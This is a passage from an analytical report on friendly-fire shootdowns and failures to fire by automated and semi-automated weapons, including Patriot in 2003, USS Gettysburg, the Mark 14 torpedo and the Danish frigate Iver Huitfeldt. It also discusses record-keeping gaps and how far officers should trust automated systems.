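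The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was working alone, not that the weapon chose its own targets. According to Scharre, the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and the operator approved the shot.

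The crew was wrong to fire, but its orders and training called for it. The crew believed the screen, which showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. If it had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, the crew could have lost its radar and been killed while waiting, and the rules of engagement allowed it to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

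### The F-16

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM at the radar, damaging it but injuring no one, Fox News reported from a Central Command briefing. According to the Defense Science Board, the F-16 attacked what its side believed to be an enemy missile system. The pilot chose the wrong target after being alarmed by the Patriot's radar lock.

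It is not clear whether the battery would have fired. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports, without giving a source, that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop a launch.

Aircrews had good reason to worry about Patriots. An account quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* describes pilots who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called the radar control planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns.

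### The F/A-18

A Patriot missile killed White near Karbala on 2 April, as he was flying back to his aircraft carrier. Investigators have given two explanations for the shot, which differ quite a lot on the machine's role.

In Hawley's account, a safeguard was partly the cause. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers in standby so that people would get a second look at each target. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone set a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But his batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know which mode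 they were in or forgot it under pressure.

Hawley thinks the missile then found the F/A-18 by itself. A PAC-3, then the newest type of Patriot missile, switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. It would have searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing there and homed on the jet. Scharre treats this as a possibility, and notes that Army investigators could not establish why the missile headed for the F/A-18.

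According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the troops the battery was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary does not explain how anyone could confuse a plane's radar profile with that of a faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that, according to the investigation, soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the summary gives no details.

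The accounts from Central Command and Hawley cannot both be complete. According to Central Command, people decided to attack a contact that they and their equipment had misidentified, while according to Hawley, the weapon fired on an order that nobody meant as an order to fire. Hawley's account is more specific and explains how a fighter came to look like a ballistic missile, but it relies partly on his inference about the missile's last seconds.

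Each version, however, reveals a weak safeguard. In Central Command's version, the second battery's report looked like confirmation, but both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so whatever misled one could mislead the other. In Hawley's version, the standby rule held back a weapon that was still in automatic mode, so taking it off standby had the same effect as ordering it to fire. The director's words would have been harmless if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode.

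The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the board judged the decision with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How often Patriot was wrong

Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against the friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong. Army leaders found this rate unacceptable, and a commander can use it to judge how far to trust the system when it identifies a target. But 11 engagements are a small sample. If each had the same independent chance of being wrong, the record would be consistent with an underlying rate between about 2 and 52 per cent.

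The system's error rate looks far lower when measured against how often it could have observed friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two wrong shots in even two million observations would be a rate of one in a million. The two rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

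Despite these errors, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties. The board counts eight certain successes and one probable success, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims nine out of nine.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was American or British. The crews would have said they thought they were shooting at missiles, but Coyle also argued that a system unable to tell missiles from aircraft needs much stricter rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the self-defence rules had not been robust enough to protect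 a friendly aircraft.

### Trust and training

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's protocol was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with nine missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

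In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the shootdowns to decisions others had made years earlier.

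As he tells it, the Army automated much of the operators' work without asking which tasks would be left for them or whether people could do those well. Operational tests then showed that Patriot's software misclassified some contacts. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and warnings about it did not reach training courses or tactical manuals. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews practised set drills and passed their evaluations by performing them correctly, so they believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

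This study of two accidents was done after the fact, when warnings tend to look clearer than they did at the time. It also cannot show how much harm the crews' trust did overall, because the same habit of firing quickly helped them against nine real missiles. But the test results are hard to dismiss as hindsight, because the misclassifications were recorded before the war, though the soldiers who most needed to know about them did not.

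Crews in Hawley's account did not know enough about how Patriot could fail to predict its behavior. Operators who believed the system was infallible had no reason to question an anti-radiation missile symbol near an air base. Knowing that Patriot could mistake a descending jet for such a missile would have given them one.

### What changed after 2003

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission from an Air Force controller, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such a request, and Hawley judged that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. The Patriots launched nothing more during the invasion, and by luck no more ballistic missiles arrived. To prevent a third wrong attack, the commanders had accepted that the batteries would probably fail to stop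 a real missile. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Army also gave battalion command posts satellite radios for voice and data, and changed the software to identify and classify objects better. Trainees now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question a classification. But Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training substantially and that operators still leave the job before they become truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

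The Defense Science Board mainly recommended more operator control. Hawley's own team also wanted soldiers to make the final decisions, but he has come to doubt how much supervision can achieve. People are poor at watching a screen for hours and then stepping in within a minute, and he argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He would still keep the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot. He recommends training crews on hard cases and building trust step by step, from experience of where the system works and where it does not.

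Scharre is more positive about the crews' contribution. They failed to prevent either shootdown, but they quickly regained control and kept each error from being repeated. In his view, a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft, since the conditions behind the loss of the Tornado would have recurred and Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Nobody can test this, but the argument is stronger for the Tornado, where a lasting fault in the criteria could have led to the shootdown of other descending jets, than for the F/A-18, whose loss Scharre regards as too unusual to be likely to happen again.

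### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was directing air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Some hours earlier, the group had carried out its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. F/A-18s were returning to land on the carrier.

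The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 for a cruise missile and fired an SM-2 interceptor at it. The two aviators watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later the Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18, whose pilot lit the afterburners. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times. The Navy released its investigation almost a year later, with a short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

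The investigation attributes the decision to shoot to the ship's captain, so by the Pentagon's definitions this was not an autonomous engagement, even though Aegis has an automatic mode. The case is still relevant to autonomous weapons because they would have to rely on the same kind of machine-assembled information that the captain used.

Several of the machines that supplied the picture were working badly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* goes through the faults:

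- The IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies, and sometimes failed to match replies with the tracks from other sensors.
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. Air Force Times puts one outage that evening at about three hours.
- The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the first shot.
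- An early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Having different sources of information normally protects a crew because the sources fail for different reasons. These faults had different causes, but they were so frequent that several could easily occur on the same night.

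Some of the problems were not limited to the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF turned up "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Over 30 American warships had been in sustained combat in the region.

A last automatic check should still have protected the jets. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the incident, the ship's missile system sends an encrypted IFF query before every shot and will not fire if a valid reply identifies the target as friendly. But the lack of a reply does not prove that a target is hostile, because the cause may be an enemy, a dead transponder, a missing code or a fault in the equipment that sends the query. A system that held its fire whenever it received no reply would protect friendly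 aircraft with broken transponders, but it would also never fire at enemy missiles, which do not reply either.

A new shift took over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so an unknown contact heading for the carrier looked like an attack. Several sailors told investigators that the IFF failed often. A crew can work around such a fault by checking contacts in other ways, but only if the people on watch know about it.

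Investigators nevertheless concluded that the crews had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. Some data indicated that the jets were friendly, and sailors who should have challenged the identification did not do so effectively, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, had rejoined it a few days earlier and had taken no part in planning the strikes. That evening, its captain was surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned returning strike aircraft to air defence.

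Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks on what others had identified as a missile. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The investigation found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, though this would have meant recognising the error within about a minute.

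Human approval can limit the damage from a weapon to a single mistake if the person learns something between one shot and the next. On the Gettysburg, the same false belief led to two launches and almost a third, much as a faulty program might have done. The first missile destroyed one aircraft and the second narrowly missed another.

Investigators held the captain responsible but acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had narrowed the options. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame for failing to assess how much risk had built up in the group. The Navy concluded that the episode was preventable at several levels, which makes it difficult to identify the most important cause. It has since started 15 training initiatives.

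### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 1 March 2026, US time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during a war with Iran. All six aviators ejected safely. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which US Central Command issued the next day while the cause was still under investigation.

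That first statement does not specify the weapon or who or what misidentified the jets. If a person chose the targets, the case resembles the F-16 pilot's attack on the Patriot radar and the Gettysburg captain's decision, and is evidence that people under attack also misidentify friends, sometimes more than once in a single episode. If a battery's software classified the jets as hostile and the crew accepted it, the case is closer to the Tornado. Either a confused crew or a faulty classification can produce several wrong shots, so the number of aircraft lost does not show which happened.

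### What accident records leave out

Accident reports rarely say how many times the same equipment worked properly. The 2003 invasion is unusual because the Defense Science Board published the number of sorties and enemy missiles alongside the number of shootdowns, though it put observations of friendly aircraft only "in the millions". Reports on the Gettysburg's two shots give no comparable figure. Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023, which indicates the scale of the threat but not how many friendly aircraft the ships' crews correctly left alone.

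Studies based on accidents have the same limitation. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air-defence systems, examines the Patriot cases and the shooting down of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine Airlines 752 in 2020. These cases can show how crews and machines fail together. But since all of them ended in a wrong shot, they cannot show whether more automation makes one more or less likely.

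Near misses are even harder to count. Central Command's first release on the Gettysburg mentioned only the aircraft the ship shot down, and the public learned the official findings on the second and third jets a year later. Hawley knows of "close calls" with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 only from anecdotes. The pilots who shook off a Patriot's radar lock in 2003 survived, so their encounter is not among the three incidents the Defense Science Board lists.

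Secrecy further limits the evidence. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot and the Army's inquiry reports are classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary on White's death, and the summary didn't explain why the crews were fooled. The Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions in the Gettysburg investigation. According to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025), the captain had left the ship on 30 January 2025 in what officials called a scheduled change of command, so the departure is ambiguous evidence of what the Navy thought.

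Sources also differ on some basic facts. Scharre dates the Tornado's loss to 24 March, but the British inquiry dates it to 23 March local time. The Defense Science Board counts 22 Patriot units from coalition countries in the 2003 war, while the US Army counts 13.

The hardest problem is mixed causes, which better record-keeping would not remove. The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the aircraft's broken IFF. A working transponder would have prevented the shot, and a short delay by the crew probably would have too. Nobody can divide the blame into percentages when either change would have been enough. Central Command emphasised the failed transponder, while the Army's investigators criticised a culture of unquestioning trust. A database that recorded one cause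 per accident could file the same two deaths under equipment failure or human error, and either entry would be accurate.

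## Weapons that failed to fire, and weapons commanders would not use

Failures to fire are less well documented in public sources than unintended engagements. The best-documented case is the Mark 14, the torpedo that American submarines carried into the Second World War. It was not an autonomous weapon, because submarine captains chose its targets, but its own sensor set off the warhead. The US Navy took 21 months of war to find and correct the torpedo's three main faults, as Matthews recounts in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (2011).

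### How the Mark 14's faults hid one another

Between the wars, shipbuilders gave battleships an outer hull to absorb torpedo blasts against the side. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance responded with the Mark 6 exploder, which sensed a ship's magnetic field and set off the charge beneath the keel, where it would do the most damage. If the torpedo struck the hull instead, the impact would set off the charge. The magnetic and impact triggers used the same firing pin, according to the Naval Submarine League.

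The bureau approved the torpedo after two live shots, one of which failed. *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), a history published by the Navy, describes later practice shots in which a camera replaced the magnetic sensor. These torpedoes passed under the target ship, as intended, and the bureau counted them as successes. Crews set practice torpedoes to run deep to avoid damaging the ship, so nobody noticed if one ran even deeper, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*.

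In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippines made 45 attacks, fired at least 96 Mark 14s and sank three ships. Captains complained that torpedoes were running under their targets without exploding. In late January 1942 the bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor under a Lieutenant Commander Walker. A staff officer recalled noticing and correcting a gyroscope that Walker had turned backwards in one torpedo, apparently as a trap. Walker found no fault with the crews' work, but his report blamed them for all the failures.

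In Australia, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood took the complaints seriously. On 20 June 1942 his crews began firing torpedoes through fishing nets to measure how deep they ran. A torpedo set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25, and the average error was 11 feet. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The bureau replied that Lockwood's crews had balanced the torpedoes wrongly, so he repeated the test and got the same result. On 1 August, almost eight months after Pearl Harbor, the Navy's torpedo station conceded that it had designed and tested the depth mechanism improperly.

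The Navy had meanwhile removed several captains from command for supposed incompetence or timidity. Cox grants that some deserved it, but a captain's poor record was weak evidence against him while the torpedoes were faulty.

Correcting the depth exposed the next fault, which was in the magnetic exploder. On 9 April 1943 USS Tunney fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range, and seven of them exploded before reaching the ships they would have hit. The earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, and in some waters it set off the exploder as soon as the torpedo had armed.

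Nearly all the captains asked permission to switch the exploder off, and their superiors refused. Some did it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to justify firing more torpedoes at each. Rear Admiral Ralph Christy, who had led the development of the exploder and now commanded submarines in Australia, forbade his crews to tamper with it. Lockwood, by then in command at Pearl Harbor, persuaded Admiral Chester Nimitz with captains' reports and decoded Japanese radio messages about premature explosions. Nimitz had the Pacific Fleet's exploders switched off on 24 June 1943. But failures then seemed to become more common, because the contact mechanism was faulty too.

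Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 70% of well-aimed torpedoes run too deep, 40% of the rest explode early, and half of those that reach the hull are duds.

| Faults corrected | Pass under the target | Explode too early | Hit but do not explode | Hit and explode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Depth | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Depth and magnetic exploder | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

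The number of duds rises from nine to 50 although the contact mechanism has not changed. An officer who saw only the first row could reasonably treat duds as a minor problem, because most torpedoes never reached the point where the contact mechanism could fail.

### USS Tinosa

On 24 July 1943 USS Tinosa intercepted the Tonan Maru No. 3, a Japanese tanker of more than 19,000 tons. Two torpedoes exploded and stopped the ship. The submarine's captain, Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, had a motionless target and time to aim, so he fired more torpedoes one at a time and recorded each result. According to his patrol report, he fired 15 in total, and the last eight hit without exploding. One of them leapt out of the water near the tanker's stern. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," he wrote. He took his one remaining torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for examination.

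Daspit had heard and seen the hits, which ruled out the usual explanations of poor aim and wrong depth. Nor could a magnetic exploder firing too early explain torpedoes that reached the hull without exploding. If the contact mechanism had worked even half the time, the chance of eight duds in a row would have been 1 in 256.

Inspectors found nothing wrong with the torpedo that Daspit had saved, and the reason the mechanism failed was still unknown. On 31 August, Lockwood had three torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. The third did not explode, and a diver attached a line to the live warhead so that the Navy could take it apart. The firing mechanism worked in glancing hits but jammed when a torpedo hit squarely, so the textbook shot, at a right angle to the hull, was the most likely to fail. Until the Navy had a new part, captains improved their results by aiming for glancing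 hits.

The Mark 14 often failed to hit the enemy, but it could also endanger the submarine that fired it by circling back toward it. Cox knows of no American submarine sunk this way by a Mark 14, but USS Tang was sunk by its own Mark 18, a newer type.

### The Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt

On 9 March 2024 the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt shot down four drones over the southern Red Sea in just under an hour. The Houthis had sent a group of 15, according to Naval News' *Danish Frigate Cuts Red Sea Mission Short After Technical Issues* (2024). For about 30 minutes of the fight, the ship could not launch its air-defence missiles.

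The fullest public account is Forsvarskommandoen's *Redegørelse (uklassificeret udgave)* (2024), an unclassified report by the Danish Defence Command. An error arose in one of the ship's two missile launchers after the first shot. The crew fired two more missiles, and the error then spread to the other launcher, which should have been a backup.

A 35 mm gun also stopped working and did not work again until after the last drone was down, and the captain estimated that about half of the 76 mm shells had burst too early. The command judged the risk from drones limited because the ship still had its primary weapon against them, but thought a simultaneous missile attack would have increased the risk. It may have underestimated the risk from drones, since both types of gun had malfunctioned. However, investigators could not confirm the captain's estimate, and shells from the same batches performed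 normally in a trial on a sister ship.

When the missiles failed in March 2024, the crew at first mistook the fault for a software weakness in the connection between one radar and the fire-control system. The Danish procurement agency already knew of this weakness, which could make the connection lock up if operators worked in a certain way. During training in December 2023, the crew had at least twice had trouble passing data between the fire-control system and the ship's command system. They were told that this came from the simulator and could not happen in action, but they changed their procedures to avoid it.

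On 13 March the agency restricted the suspect radar to air warning. The next day the captain concluded that the ship had to leave for a less dangerous area, where it helped protect an American aircraft carrier. A week later the agency lifted the restriction because it now thought the problem was a previously unrecorded kind of fault in a launcher.

The crew had also accidentally triggered an error in the command system. Defense News (2024) reports that this error made the missile problem worse, but according to the command's report, it apparently made no difference because the launchers had already failed.

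Senior officials learned of the problem slowly. The ship's first report mentioned "a few challenges" and said the captain trusted the systems. On 11 March the captain told the chief of defence, General Flemming Lentfer, that the faults could have decided the fight if more threats had appeared. Two days later, Lentfer told party leaders and members of parliament about the four drones but not about the faults. On 15 March the ministry received a single sentence saying work was under way to fix challenges with weapon systems.

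The Danish outlet Olfi then published details from the captain's confidential report, and the government dismissed Lentfer on 3 April. The defence minister cited a breach of trust over the missing information, according to Reuters' *Danish Frigate Suffered Weapon System Failure in Red Sea Combat* (2024). The minister's speech to parliament, Forsvarsministeriet's *Talepapir til FOU samrådsspørgsmål B vedr. hændelsen på Iver Huitfeldt* (2024), adds that the command claimed to have given the ministry the details at a meeting on 18 March, but withdrew the claim after checking its notes.

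The failure lasted half an hour and killed nobody, but it kept ships out of service for much longer. Naval News reports that the mission ended about two weeks early. In December 2024 the ministry was still looking for the fault and expected to finish in early 2025, according to Forsvarsministeriet's *Status på afdækning af fejl på luftforsvarsmissilsystemet på Iver Huitfeldt*. Air-defence problems also kept Iver Huitfeldt and its sister ship Niels Juel from joining a NATO naval force as planned that year, Jyllands-Posten reports in *Problemer med vigtigt materiel har begrænset Forsvarets opgaver* (2026).

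### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia tested the Uran-9, an armed robot vehicle the size of a small tank, in Syria. Operators drove it and fired its weapons by remote control. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference in April 2018 that operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, instead of the intended several kilometres.

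Hills and buildings can block the control signal. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* reports 17 signal losses of up to a minute and two of up to an hour and a half. A crew can plan for a one-minute loss of control, but a vehicle left uncontrolled for 90 minutes is useless in a fight and might be captured. Business Insider's *The Russian army has a cool new robot tank* reports that the main gun sometimes fired late or not at all and that the targeting systems were unstable.

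An internal BAE Systems report, which Overt Defense quotes in *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019), found that the Uran-9 had "limited autonomous capabilities" without a signal and little ability to find, identify and attack enemies without human input. More autonomy might have kept the vehicle fighting when the signal failed, but its commander would have had to rely more on the software's choice of target.

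The 19 breaks cannot be converted into a failure rate because these accounts do not give the total hours of operation. The programme continued after the trials, and Task & Purpose reported in January 2019 that the Russian army had adopted the vehicle.

### Working weapons that stayed unused

Commanders may also avoid a weapon that works, because they distrust it or cannot foresee what it will hit. Distrust of the Mark 13, the US Navy's air-launched torpedo, outlasted the weapon's faults. Before the war, the Navy told pilots to drop it low and slow so that it would survive hitting the water. This made the aircraft easy to shoot down, and at Midway in June 1942 the Navy lost nearly all its torpedo bombers without scoring a hit. Tests after the battle showed that the angle of entry mattered more than speed or height. Low, slow drops damaged more torpedoes because they hit the water at a flat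 angle.

After Midway the Navy gave its carriers more dive bombers and fewer torpedo bombers. By mid-1944 the Mark 13 torpedo was much better, and aircraft could drop it from 800 feet at 260 knots. But Cox lists the shortage of torpedo bombers as one reason American aircraft sank disappointingly few ships at the Battle of the Philippine Sea that June. The Navy's decision had been reasonable in 1942, but rebuilding squadrons and retraining crews takes longer than fitting a new part, so a weapon can take longer to regain commanders' trust than it took to lose it.

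The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile posed a different problem because it could search as designed and still attack the wrong ship. According to the directory entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a crew launched it in the general direction of a target. Short of the target's expected position, it began to weave from side to side, scanning for enemy radar signals and searching with its own radar. Once it locked on to a ship, it flew in just above the waves.

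The missile could reach targets 250 nautical miles away, a flight of about half an hour. It might then have to search some 700 square nautical miles. If neutral ships are scattered at random, averaging one in an area that size, and the missile is equally likely to lock on to any ship it could find, it has about a 63 per cent chance of attacking the intended warship. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the search area is four times as large and the chance falls to about 25 per cent.

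This may understate the missile's ability, because an enemy radar signal could have helped it distinguish a warship from a freighter. But an enemy captain could switch the radar off. An American captain would therefore need to know how old the sighting was and what other ships were nearby before firing, and at long range this information was likely to be poor. A missile that hit the wrong ship would also have failed to hit the right one, so both failures could happen at once. Firing more missiles would raise both the chance of hitting the enemy and the number of neutral ships at risk.

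A captain who could send an aircraft to identify the target, or move closer and use a missile with a shorter flight, would lose little by not firing the Tomahawk. The choice would be harder if the enemy was about to fire and no other weapon could reach it. If the only ships in the area were enemy warships, it would hardly matter that the missile selects its own target. The decision depends on the place and the traffic as much as on the weapon, so a captain might refuse to use it in the Mediterranean but fire it readily in mid-Atlantic.

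The Navy seems never to have fired an anti-ship Tomahawk at an enemy ship. Tomahawks first saw combat in 1991, when the United States launched 288 at Iraq, all land-attack versions. The Navy retired the anti-ship version in the early 1990s. Distrust of how it searched for targets may have contributed, but the Soviet fleet, its most obvious target, was also disappearing.

The Navy has since given Tomahawks a satellite link, so operators can redirect a missile in flight. The newest anti-ship version also has a seeker for moving ships. With a working link, a commander no longer has to rely entirely on a forecast made at launch. If an enemy jams the link, the commander has to rely on that forecast again.

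### Failed parts, failed links and failed decisions

When a weapon fails in an attack, the commander needs to know whether a part broke, a signal failed or the weapon made the wrong decision. Tinosa's firing pins and the Danish launchers failed after people had chosen the right target and ordered the attack. The Uran-9 lost its control link. The Mark 14's magnetic exploder comes closest to a wrong decision, because it reacted to a magnetic signal as designed, but the signal came from the earth. None of these failures was a refusal like those some AI models produce.

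The remedy depends on the cause. A working spare can replace a broken part, and a relay aircraft may restore a lost link, but the Navy could stop the magnetic exploder's failures only by changing its firing rule or switching it off.

The distinction is especially important for drones whose software takes over near the target. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that drone autonomy is improving but still needs significant involvement from pilots. His study draws on interviews with members of the Ukrainian armed forces, among others. A drone can therefore miss for human, electronic or mechanical reasons, which a single hit rate does not distinguish.

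Suppose pilots launch 100 drones with automatic final guidance. Fifteen have motor or battery failures, and jamming cuts off another 35 before their pilots can select a target. The software takes over on the remaining 50, and 40 of them hit. The overall hit rate is 40 per cent, but the hit rate among drones the software took over is 80 per cent. On a day without jamming, the software would take over on 85 drones and 68 would hit, though the guidance had not improved.

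A commander needs the overall hit rate to decide how many drones to bring. To decide whether to trust the software in the last seconds, a commander needs the guidance figure and needs to know what the other ten drones did. If all ten crashed in an empty field, they would be failures to engage, but if one flew into an ambulance, it would also be an unintended engagement. Manufacturers can quote the guidance figure and soldiers the overall hit rate, and both figures can be accurate.

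### Failures that nobody counts

A wrong shot that kills someone usually brings an official inquiry, but if a weapon fails to fire and nobody dies, its crew may simply repair it. The Danish faults did lead to an investigation, but the public learned of them only through a leak, after politicians had heard about the drones the ship shot down. Outside combat, the same launcher error might have appeared only in a maintenance log. The known cases are therefore probably a small share of all failures to fire, though nobody knows how small, and they are probably more serious than the typical failure.

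Crews and officials also have reasons not to report failures. Submarine captains who had disabled their exploders against orders falsified their reports, so the Navy's records overstated what each torpedo achieved. The bureau tended to blame crews, which gave honest captains a reason to keep quiet too. Steckler recommends that the Pentagon set up feedback channels that reward candour. Such channels might have led to an earlier fix for the Mark 14's problems.

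Even a government may not know how much of its equipment works. In November 2026 Denmark's national auditors reported that 14 of the 27 types of equipment the defence ministry considers especially important had problems in 2025. According to Jyllands-Posten, in 2023 the ministry had replaced its outdated reports on the equipment's condition, but the new ones gave it a worse overview. The auditors withheld some findings because the ministry thought publishing them could harm Danish security. That is a fair reason, since an enemy could exploit known faults, but withholding the findings also keeps allied commanders and outside researchers from learning how common the faults are.

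Incomplete records can mislead the people who set a weapon's threshold. Suppose a weapon makes two wrong attacks and misses 40 targets it should have attacked, and its owners consider a wrong attack ten times as bad as a miss. The misses have done twice as much harm as the wrong attacks. But if investigators record both wrong attacks and only four of the misses, the wrong attacks appear to have done five times as much harm. The owners would be tempted to make the weapon more cautious, which would make it miss even more targets.

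In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, Deveraux (2026) suggests a database of mishaps with autonomous weapons, modelled on the military's records of aviation accidents, as part of holding commanders accountable for unintended engagements. If the database covered only those engagements, it would omit faults like the one on Iver Huitfeldt. Crews would also have to report when a weapon failed to engage a target but nobody was harmed, and how often it had a target and worked.

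## What surveys and experiments show about officers' trust

Accident and fault records show how weapons have performed, but an officer's decision to use a weapon depends on what the officer believes about it. Trust in a system is calibrated when people rely on it as much as its performance justifies. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even though the machine is more reliable.

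To calibrate their trust in a machine, soldiers have to know where it fails. In a hypothetical example, a soldier who identifies 85 per cent of vehicles correctly works with a classifier that gets 95 per cent right in clear air but only 60 per cent in dust. If 100 vehicles appear in each condition, a soldier who always follows the classifier gets 155 right, one who always ignores it gets 170, and one who follows it only in clear air gets 180. A soldier who knew only the classifier's average of 77.5 per cent would have reason to ignore it altogether, because that is below the soldier's own 85 per cent.

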